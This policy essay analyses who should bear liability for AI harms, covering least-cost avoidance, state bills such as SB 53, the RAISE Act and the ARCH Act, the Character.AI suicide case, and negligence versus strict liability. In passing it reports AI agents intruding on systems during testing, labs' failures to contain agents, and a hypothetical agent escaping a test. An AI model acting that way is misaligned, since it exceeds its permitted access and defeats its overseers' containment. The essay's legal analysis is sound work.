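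Sometimes it is unclear who should have prevented a harm, even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a hypothetical system that gives a user false but plausible medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions is cheapest.

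*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The court reasoned that the summaries express Google's own business activities, a reason unrelated to the cost of prevention. But the least-cost test would probably give the same result, because millions of people checking every summary would spend far more time in total than Google would need to improve the product, and summaries that everyone has to check are not much use.

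Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, warns that a physician, driver or loan officer can look like the cheapest cost avoider while having little control over the risks built into an AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar mismatch, in which a supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be liable while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across all uses. He would judge this by who controls the training data, the model's design and the monitoring.

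This looks more like a correction to Calabresi's test than a replacement for it, despite Segal's title. A doctor who would have to redo every analysis by hand can't avoid the harm cheaply once those hours are counted as a cost. Segal also builds on Calabresi's later work with Hirschoff. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), they asked who was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Their version is useful for AI because courts and legislators don't have to work out the costs themselves. A legislator who had never heard of the $2 million safeguard could still see that the developer was most likely to discover it.

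*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find that the developer is the party best placed to prevent harm, and that operators can do less as models become more autonomous or when developers know more than they do. The support for this finding is somewhat weaker than that suggests, because *Mapping AI Policy* quotes two of the scholars cited for it, the law professors Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, as writing that neither the developer nor the hospital is precisely in that position when a medical AI causes harm.

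Who should bear the duty may also change as the technology improves. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a theoretical model of harm from false AI outputs. They found that making operators liable can be worthwhile only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change over time. A statute that permanently assigns the duty to one party could therefore soon be outdated. A safer statute would list the facts relevant to assigning the duty, such as who controlled the safeguard, who set the permissions and who received a warning.

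### When nobody knows who should act

The test is weak when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows which could do it more cheaply. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) mentions two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which someone is drowning, each of whom may hope that the other will jump in. The paper shows that liability makes both parties spend too little on precautions in such cases, because a precaution by either party lowers the expected liability of both, but only the party who takes it pays for it.

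A developer could easily assume that deployers will filter dangerous requests, while the deployers assume that the developer already has. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that regulation works better in this situation, because a regulator can fine a party for skipping its precaution even if no accident follows. They acknowledge that they are describing an ideal regulator and that companies may capture a real one. Still, a law can reduce the confusion by assigning precautions in advance. It might require the developer to test for certain dangerous abilities and publish the results, and the deployer to have a human approve large payments.

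Even this division may be too simple when a developer keeps updating a model with data from its customers' users. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends joint liability for such systems because fixing them takes cooperation. It recommends holding the deployer liable first when the deployer adapts an open model to a specific purpose.

### Should whoever has the most resources be responsible?

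If responsibility depended on blame alone, developers and users could both deny fault by pointing to the agent's autonomy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) therefore offers a more practical criterion based on each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources for remedying harm afterwards. Frontier AI companies and large technology firms would rank high on both. This criterion does not go as far as making the party with the most resources responsible for everything.

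Calabresi's test already includes part of this argument, because skill and access lower the cost of prevention, though money alone does not. The developer's safeguard costs only $2 million because the developer employs people who understand the model, holds its weights and logs, and can send one update to every customer.

A separate argument for making rich companies pay after an accident is that they can spread the loss among their customers. A loss that would ruin one victim might add a few cents to each customer's bill. Roger Traynor, a judge on California's supreme court, made this argument in a 1944 case about an exploding soda bottle, writing that "the risk of injury can be insured by the manufacturer" and spread among the public as a cost of doing business. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) extends his reasoning to most companies that train or deploy AI.

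Geistfeld (2024), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, credits Calabresi with noticing that people use "risk distribution" for several different aims: using scarce resources efficiently, spreading losses widely, or making the distribution of wealth fairer. The case for assigning prevention to the most skilled party rests on efficiency, while Traynor's case rests on spreading losses. Someone who thinks rich companies should pay simply because they are rich is appealing to fairness, and a tax would serve that aim better because it would reach every rich company, not only those connected to an accident.

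A "deep pocket" is a defendant that people sue mainly because it can pay. One objection to deep-pocket liability is that wealth alone doesn't justify holding a firm liable for a risk it did not create. Suppose the deployer that switched off its approval step rents servers from a large cloud company. If the cloud company had to pay the $200 million, it would probably raise prices for all its customers, and the careful ones would pay as much extra as the deployer. The usual reply is that a cloud company may be able to see a dangerous agent and stop it. That is a good reason to hold the company liable if it ignored a warning, but its liability would then be based on its own failure rather than its wealth.

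Deep-pocket liability also makes other parties less careful. In the example, the deployer would save $50,000 by dropping the approval step and leave the developer with $2 million of extra expected losses. Dividing the loss in fixed shares only partly solves this. A deployer that bore 2% of the loss would save $40,000 by restoring the approval step, which is less than the $50,000 the step costs.

A better reply is to add an exception for careless deployers. The developer pays by default, but a deployer that failed to take reasonable care bears the loss it could have avoided. Schäfer and Schönenberger find that a similar defence against careless victims gives both sides the right incentives as long as courts set the required level of care correctly. Victims' carelessness matters less when they are strangers to the AI system, because they usually could not have prevented the harm.

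Herbosch raises a different concern, that AI products can bring benefits that neither their developers nor their users capture. A self-driving car that learns from today's journeys may prevent accidents years from now, and heavy liability could delay such products. This is a reason to use public money to cover some of the risk, as Herbosch suggests for certain cases, but not to leave the loss with whoever was injured.

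Wealth does matter in one more way: liability will deter the least-cost avoider only if that party can pay.

### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies can take on more of the duty to prevent harm than anyone else. When harm happens during testing, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, there is no deployer to share that duty. These companies can study their own models, correct a model after an incident and pay for damage they cause. They are much less able to repair other organisations' systems or foresee what each customer will do with a model.

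Developers are poor judges of whether they have done enough to prevent harm. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm but delay a new model by a month, sending $50 million of business to a competitor. The developer will count the cost as $52 million. Society loses far less, because the competitor gains most of what the developer loses. The developer could therefore decide against the safeguard even if it had to pay for every accident. A rule that imposed the same delay on all competitors would prevent most of the $50 million loss.

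Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that frontier AI companies have several reasons to spend too little on safety. They are racing for market share, safety research has high upfront costs, competitors can benefit from it without paying, and founders tend to be overconfident. Trout recommends an insurance mandate and works for a company that insures AI risks, but these pressures would exist whatever the remedy.

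Liability can give developers a reason not to look for dangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects developers to investigate and disclose less when their findings could expose them to lawsuits, even though society relies heavily on them to discover the risks. His warning is more credible because he otherwise defends negligence law as the main basis for AI liability. He wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

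Voluntary promises do not solve this problem. It is fairly easy to verify that a company submitted a model for testing but, as *Mapping AI Policy* points out, much harder to check whether its internal safety practices match its public commitments. Even a legal duty to disclose can leave gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. If so, defining its scope more clearly would help more than another voluntary promise.

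### Large technology firms

A large technology firm's duties should depend on its role in each case. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that Google is a cloud provider, data supplier, model developer and deployer. When Google trains a model, it should have the same duties as any frontier developer. When it puts AI summaries in its search results, it is also the deployer, so few other parties could be responsible for any harm.

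A firm that hosts customers' AI agents on its cloud can suspend an agent once someone reports that it is causing damage, which is the first part of repairing the harm. The firm is much less able to predict which customers will misuse its servers, and if it feared liability for all of them, it might refuse legitimate ones. It may also be reluctant to cut off a customer that pays it billions, or too eager to cut off a rival. It seems reasonable to require hosts to act on credible warnings, but not to prevent every harm their customers cause with AI.

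### Nonprofits

Nonprofits are best suited to research, especially where a developer would prefer not to know the answer. They cannot change a closed model or halt its release, so they cannot carry the duty to prevent harm.

An outside tester should not be liable for a catastrophe merely because it missed a danger. A group with a budget of a few million dollars could not pay a $1 billion judgment, and it might stop testing to avoid the risk of one. The developer should also keep its own duty to prevent harm. If developers could escape liability by hiring a tester, they would look for the least demanding one.

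### Government bodies

The agency in the example was a poor choice for preventing the harm directly, because inspecting 1,000 deployers would have cost it $15 million. Checking that one developer had installed its safeguard might cost $200,000. Government bodies are most useful when they verify and enforce precautions that somebody else takes. They can also bind all competitors at once, which no company or nonprofit can do. Coase considered direct regulation as an alternative to private bargains for cases such as smoke, which can affect a vast number of people.

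*Mapping AI Policy* says that an agency needs technical expertise and a budget, as well as legal powers, to enforce rules, and that the likelihood of getting caught deters companies far more than the size of the penalty. If so, funding inspectors may do more good than raising fines. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) noted growing doubts about whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the EU's AI Act. An unenforced rule can be worse than no rule, because the public may believe that someone is checking.

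Governments can also fund research and coordinate repairs after a large incident, but they should not be the first to compensate victims. A developer that expects taxpayers to cover the $1 billion loss has as little reason to buy the $2 million safeguard as one that expects the victims to bear it.

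## Defining who can be sued: size thresholds, partners, nonprofits and open models

A legislature that gives "the developer" a duty to prevent harm must define which organisations that word covers. One company may train the model, another may supply the chips or buy a licence, and a charity may appoint the board. The definition determines which of them a victim can sue, and companies' lawyers will look for ways to argue that their clients fall outside it.

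### Compute, revenue and harm thresholds

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, and New York's RAISE Act both start with a compute threshold. They apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a general-purpose model. One H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 8,000 years to perform that many. Anthropic could have done it in three days with all the chips it had at the end of 2025. At the price OpenAI seems to have paid for computing that year, a training run of that size would have cost about $130 million, nearly eight times METR's award from the Audacious Project.

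Both laws apply their heavier duties only to "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts affiliates' revenue too, and defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that the bill's sponsors raised the threshold from $100 million in response to opposition.

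New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by compute. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It adopts California's revenue test and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

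Legislators chose these thresholds for transparency and safety planning, not for damages. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers. A company that crosses SB 53's $500 million threshold has to publish more documents. If a liability statute used the same threshold to decide who paid for a catastrophe, crossing it could cost a company billions, and companies would try much harder to stay below it.

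A developer can measure compute before anything goes wrong. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best options for picking out models that deserve closer scrutiny. They are less good at measuring danger. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* says existing counts can miss distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and that further training after the main run may add a lot of capability with little compute. A developer could also stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a 10²⁶ threshold, and let its model work longer on each answer. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls compute thresholds acceptable for getting the largest labs to talk to the government, but predicts that they will fail in any rule that imposes substantial burdens.

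The right threshold also depends on its purpose. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American figure.

Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can pay, but it excludes money from investors. A start-up could raise $5 billion and release a frontier model before it had sold anything. Revenue can also be low at a company with millions of users. Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families sued over harm to their children, took in at most $5.3 million a month, or less than $64 million a year, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

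Under a harm threshold, whether a rule applies depends on the size of the disaster. SB 53 uses one to define the risks that developers must plan for, setting it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No developer can be certain in advance that it will cause that much harm, so a harm threshold alone cannot determine who should carry insurance.

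| Test | Typical figure | When a company knows where it stands | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Before release | Dangerous models that took less compute to train |
| Revenue | $500 million in the previous year | Once a year | Well-funded companies that sell little |
| Harm done | 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | After the disaster | Serious harm just below the line |

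An Illinois bill, SB 3444, defines catastrophe with figures close to those in the table's last row, but uses the definition to protect developers from liability for such disasters, provided that they did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

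### A model bill for catastrophic harm

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a template for state legislatures. The act would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. It combines a compute threshold with a harm threshold and has no revenue threshold.

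A defendant must have conducted or directed a training run above 10²⁶ operations. It must also develop, maintain or control a "frontier AI model", meaning one that can work across several kinds of mental task and could cause a catastrophe. The Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies the 10²⁶ threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the developer. The bill's version is better because a company that has trained one very large model remains liable if it later distils a small, dangerous one. But a company that has never done so large a run can't be sued under the bill, however dangerous its model is.

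The capability test is less useful. A model that has caused a catastrophe was capable of causing one, so the test excludes nobody after the fact. Before a catastrophe, a developer may not know whether its model qualifies.

Any of four outcomes counts as a catastrophe:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
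- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

The act counts deaths and injuries from one event or added up over a year across all of a developer's models, so it could apply to a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides. A parent relying on that provision would have to prove the cause of 99 other deaths as well as their own child's, which probably no single claimant could do.

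The property figure may be too narrow, because a cyberattack that cost businesses $5 billion in lost sales might not damage any property. The infrastructure test has no number attached, so a developer cannot tell how long a power cut must last to count. Wherever the line falls, similar victims will get different treatment. If 99 people die, their families must rely on ordinary law and perhaps prove negligence, but if one more person dies, none of the families would have to.

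### Joint and several liability

Under the ARCH Act, every frontier developer in the "chain of development" is jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect full damages from any one of them. That company must then recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose Company A trains a model and Company B, another frontier developer, retrains it to run chemical plants. An accident causes $3 billion of harm. A court finds A 20% responsible and B 80%, but B has only $500 million. If each company owed only its own share, the victims would get $600 million from A and $500 million from B, leaving $1.9 billion unpaid. Under joint and several liability, the victims would get the full $3 billion, and A would pay $2.5 billion of it, more than four times its share.

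The argument for this result is that somebody has to bear the risk that B can't pay, and A is better placed to do so than the victims. A chose to do business with B and could have required proof of insurance. But A may respond by refusing to license its models to any company smaller than itself, which would concentrate the industry further. Many American states limit the rule to defendants with a large share of the fault, often half. In this example, that would release A and leave the victims $1.9 billion short again.

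The case for holding A liable is weaker when it did not choose B. The bill's chain includes the developer of any model that another developer distilled, even if a rival distilled it without permission. A could still argue that its contribution was too remote to count as a legal cause. A legislature might want to hold A liable for leaving its model easy to copy, but it should decide that openly rather than through a definition.

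### Exemptions and indemnities

Nobody outside the chain of development is liable under the bill. Those exempt include deployers, resellers, cloud hosts, end users, toolmakers and universities, unless they belong to the same managed group as a developer in the chain.

This protects small businesses, but it also protects a deployer that deliberately switches off a safeguard. Victims could still sue that deployer for negligence, because the bill preserves other law. But the bill gives the developer a right to recover money only from other developers. It would be better to let the developer pay the victims first and then recover from a careless deployer, so that victims would not have to wait for the two to settle their dispute. The Institute's companion bill on defective products, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), does authorise joint and several liability across the AI value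 chain.

The exemption for universities seems to do very little. It covers only universities that are not themselves frontier developers in the chain, and those would not be liable anyway. A university that trained a frontier model would probably be liable, even though the summary says universities are exempt. Several exemptions also refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. Fixing these mistakes in the template would be easy and could avoid expensive arguments in court.

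An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. Developers can put one in their standard terms, so a small business that builds on a model has to reimburse the developer if a victim sues. The ARCH Act voids any indemnity that someone other than a frontier developer gives to a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. An indemnity also gives the developer less reason to be careful.

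That argument is weaker for a large bank that negotiates a discount in return for covering the risks of its own trading system. The bank knows how it will use the model and can afford the loss. A narrower rule could void indemnities in standard terms but allow them where the customer had negotiated the clause, had insurance to back it and controlled the risk. The bill also makes indemnities unenforceable only in the courts of the state that adopts it, so a developer could try to enforce its contract elsewhere.

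### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes that happen within five years of the release, including those caused by models that other people derive from it. The bill's general rule, which covers all frontier developers, has neither the foreseeability condition nor the time limit. It is unclear from the text whether the open-weight clause replaces the general rule or adds to it. If it replaces the rule, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing its weights, which is very unlikely to be the intention. If it adds to the rule, the five-year limit has no effect, because the developer would still be liable under the general rule after five years.

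Developers would object that they cannot recall a published model, correct it or see who is using it. Supporters can answer that this is why the developer should consider the risk before release, when it still has a choice. Both points are correct, and the rule's main effect might be that companies stop releasing their most capable models. They earn nothing directly from most people who download the weights, so they would be accepting a very large risk with little income to cover it. Outside researchers would then lose models that they can now study without permission. A foreseeability requirement would give developers little protection, since everyone in the field knows that users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

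Under a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights becomes the developer of the new version. This places responsibility on whoever made the dangerous change, but that person may be anonymous or have no money.

A compromise would divide liability by what each party could have found out. The original developer would be liable for dangers it could have discovered by attacking its own model before release, including by cheap retraining. Anyone who later added a new dangerous ability would be liable for it. Courts would need expert help to separate the two, and would sometimes get it wrong. The law should also state whether the original training compute counts toward the total of someone who makes a small change to another company's model. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act count compute from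 both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a carelessly drafted law could classify a three-person research group as a frontier developer.

### Investors, licensees and cloud hosts

The best-known test of a partner's liability is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her son Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbot. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI. In 2023 the company began using Google's cloud services, and Google received a note convertible into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back.

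In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the product, but the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against it go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling established only that Garcia's allegations, if proven, could make Google liable.

The court accepted two routes to liability. Under one, Google might be liable as the supplier of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and intellectual property and took a substantial part in building its models into the app. The judge added that it would not have been enough for the app to use technology similar to what Google had made public, which should reassure researchers who publish their methods.

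Google might also have aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. The judge found knowledge plausible because Google's staff had studied the dangers of the earlier chatbot. The help was the cloud service, which Garcia alleged Google had tailored to Character.AI's needs, unlike a service that anyone can buy.

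Law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider whether anyone had corrected the earlier problems after 2021. Evidence of a correction might have defeated the inference that Google knew. Google told Law360 that it and Character.AI were entirely separate companies and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

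A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, so no court decided who was right. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News could not obtain the terms. Since nobody outside the settlement knows how much Google paid, if anything, the case is a precedent for suing a partner but does not establish that a partner can be made to pay.

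Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows why claimants want a second defendant. The company filed on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million and a first bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the company's assets "free and clear" of claims, so a buyer may owe nothing to people it injured before the sale. Garcia alleged that the 2024 deal had left behind "a shell of a company".

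Setzer died five months before that deal, so it cannot have contributed to his death. A licence fee or an investment is a poor reason to hold a partner liable if it did nothing else. An investor should share liability if it used a board seat or a contractual right to force a model's release over the safety team's objections. A licensee that runs its own copy of a model should be liable as that copy's deployer, or as its developer if it retrains it. A cloud host has a stronger case for being exempt, as long as it sells the same service to everyone. The RAISE Act already excludes companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

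Requiring actual knowledge unfortunately gives partners a reason not to look for dangers. Under the standard the Florida court applied, even recklessly failing to notice a danger would not be aiding and abetting. A statute could instead make a host or major investor liable for its own part in the harm if it received a specific, credible warning and had the power to act but did nothing.

The ARCH Act would not have helped Garcia. One death is far below its threshold, and the bill excludes passive investors, licensors and most cloud hosts. Her claims would have survived only because the bill leaves existing law in place.

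### Nonprofits

A nonprofit that trains and releases a frontier model should face the same liability as a company that does so. Its charitable status does not help the people it injures. American courts once shielded charities from many injury claims, but most states have since abandoned that protection. Although a charity has no shareholders who profit from the risk and often has no customers among whom to spread a loss, exempting charities would let a company fund one to do its most dangerous training and then license the resulting model from it.

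The ARCH Act contains no exemption for charities. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, expressly includes associations, societies and government entities among the "persons" it covers. Most nonprofits will fall outside the ARCH Act for now because they cannot afford a 10²⁶ run. But the price of computing is likely to fall, and a fixed threshold would then cover organisations that its drafters did not have in mind.

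A nonprofit that only tests models should be liable for damage its tests cause, but not for dangers it misses. Tests can cause damage because testers run dangerous models too. LawAI (2026) lists UK AISI, a government tester, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the bodies that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. If an agent escaped from a nonprofit's test and caused a catastrophe, the ARCH Act would exempt the nonprofit and hold the developer liable, even though the developer might have had no control over the test. Few testers could pay for such damage, so it would be sensible for developers to insure the tests they agree to, and for testers to lose that cover if they ignore the agreed precautions.

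The OpenAI Foundation controls a frontier developer without training models itself. Under the ARCH Act, a controlling body is liable only if it has "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. A foundation that appointed directors and then left them alone would not be liable, but one that examined every release and sometimes blocked one might be. The bill would thus penalise a foundation for oversight that the public presumably wants. A drafter could avoid this by stating that the power to delay or refuse a release does not count as managerial authority.

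Suing the foundation separately would often add little, because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. If a judgment bankrupted the company, that stake would be worth almost nothing. Victims might still want money that the foundation had already taken out of the company. The ordinary protection of shareholders from liability seems right, except where the foundation withdrew money knowing that the company might be unable to pay victims.

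### How a badly drawn line fails

A company worth $100 billion could set up a subsidiary with $50 million, let it hire its own managers and rent chips to it by the month. If the subsidiary caused a catastrophe, the ARCH Act would probably not reach the parent, because the parent had no day-to-day authority. Existing law would not help much. To hold a parent liable for its subsidiary's actions in Florida, a claimant must show that the parent dominated the subsidiary, used it for an improper purpose and caused the injury by doing so. Companies in other dangerous industries have used small subsidiaries similarly. SB 53's definition of an affiliate, which covers control of any kind, would be harder to avoid. But it could also catch a controlling foundation, or an owner that knew nothing about the work, so such owners would need a defence based on what they knew and could have stopped.

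Risky work can also move to an independent firm just below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes this easier, while lowering it catches harmless research, so it needs regular revision. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft of the bill offered a quicker route by letting the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Any new threshold for liability should apply only to models released after the change, because developers cannot take precautions in response to a rule that does not yet exist.

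A law with no size threshold can burden small developers more than large ones. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that large labs have whole compliance teams, while smaller organisations may lack the money and expertise to follow dozens of state laws. This is a good reason to excuse small developers from reports and audits, which cost money every year whether or not anything goes wrong, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from paying for a disaster. A small lab that never causes one would owe no damages, though it might have to buy insurance.

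## Choosing the legal standard: negligence, defect or strict liability

After deciding which organisations victims can sue, a legislature has to decide what victims must prove. The choice between negligence, product liability and strict liability matters more for AI than for most industries, because a developer knows far more about its own precautions than a court is likely to learn.

### Two precautions, one of them hidden

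In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board, the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for reasonable care. Under it, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

The developer in the earlier example had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and its $2 million safeguard halved the expected harm of $10 million. Suppose the developer could also take a second precaution that costs $1 million and prevents another $3 million of expected harm. Both precautions easily pass Hand's test.

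A court can see whether a developer took certain precautions, such as adding a filter that blocks requests for malicious code, which anyone with an account could check. It cannot see whether the developer took others, for example having senior engineers drop their other work to investigate whenever a test gives a strange result, because if they ignore the result, nobody will ever know what they would have found.

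The table gives yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected harm left | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First only | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Under negligence, the developer takes only the first precaution. The court considers that careful enough, so the developer pays no damages and the victims bear the remaining $5 million of expected harm. Adding the second precaution would cost the developer another $1 million and save it nothing. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any remaining harm, so it takes both precautions. This makes society $2 million a year better off, even if the court doesn't know the second precaution exists.

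The $10 million figure in the negligence column is high, because in principle a careless developer should pay only for the harm that the missing precaution would have prevented, which is $5 million here. With liability of $5 million, the developer would still take the first precaution and leave out the second.

Negligence works better if a court can sometimes tell that a developer skipped the second precaution. The developer then risks paying for the $3 million of harm the precaution would have prevented. If a court would notice the omission more than a third of the time, expected damages would exceed the precaution's $1 million cost, and the developer would take it. European evidence rules, which can force a defendant to disclose documents, work partly by making courts more likely to notice such omissions.

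Courts can also require precautions that don't work. If judges wrongly believed that a $3 million audit would prevent the remaining $5 million of harm, a developer might pay for the audit just to avoid losing a negligence suit. Under strict liability, it would have no reason to buy an audit it knew was useless.

### Defect as a middle course

A claimant in the United States usually has to prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer. The argument is then mainly about the product rather than how carefully the company behaved. An expert witness can test the product, compare it with competitors' products and suggest an improvement.

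Whether this would lead a developer to take the second precaution depends on what the precaution is. If it is a training method that makes the model less likely to deceive people, an expert might show that a rival's model has the improvement and the developer's model lacks it. If it is the engineers' habit of investigating strange results, there is no product feature to compare. Ramakrishnan says product liability would bring distortions to AI, including its distinction between products and procedures and its special focus on consumers' interests, when many of the people at risk have never bought anything from the developer.

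He also finds gaps in what product liability covers, including open release of a model's weights and its use inside the company that made it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI was testing its own agents and had not sold them to anyone, so a court might have found no product to call defective.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without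 permission, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay.

Two features of the bill would make hidden precautions matter more. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, breaking a safety law would count as a defect, and in some incidents a court could infer a defect from what happened. A claimant might then succeed without finding out what went wrong inside the company. The bill also limits strict liability where a deployer made a major unauthorised change.

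A 2026 draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would not require claimants to prove that a better design existed if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. This could help claimants when every company in an industry sells the same dangerous design. For example, a chatbot that encouraged children to hurt themselves might be unreasonable even if nobody had yet built a safer one.

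### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful. It covers only foreseeable harms that come from what makes the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner must pay for a bite however strong the cage was, but if a visitor trips over the tiger's water bowl, ordinary negligence law applies.

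Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts examine too little of what a defendant did. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, Weil expects courts to examine how a developer tested its model but not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. Negligence law would rarely require a developer to hold a model back for six months, even though that may be the most useful precaution available.

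In 2024, Weil imagined a case in which OpenAI ran all the standard tests before releasing GPT-5, but a criminal then got around the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam. He thought the company would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This may be too pessimistic, because a jury that read the engineers' messages might well decide the release was unreasonable. But the victims would first have to obtain those messages.

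That year Anthropic had proposed to California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil replied that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow every known best practice and still release a dangerous model. He agrees with Anthropic that regulators are badly placed to write detailed rules, because developers know their systems much better. He sees this as a reason to make developers pay for harm however careful they were, and let them work out how to avoid it.

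Weil answers the objection that strict liability would slow down useful AI by arguing that if a new model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for those risks, through higher prices if necessary. Expected damages would stop a release only when they came close to the benefits, which is when society should want the developer to hesitate. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would also be fairer, because it would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

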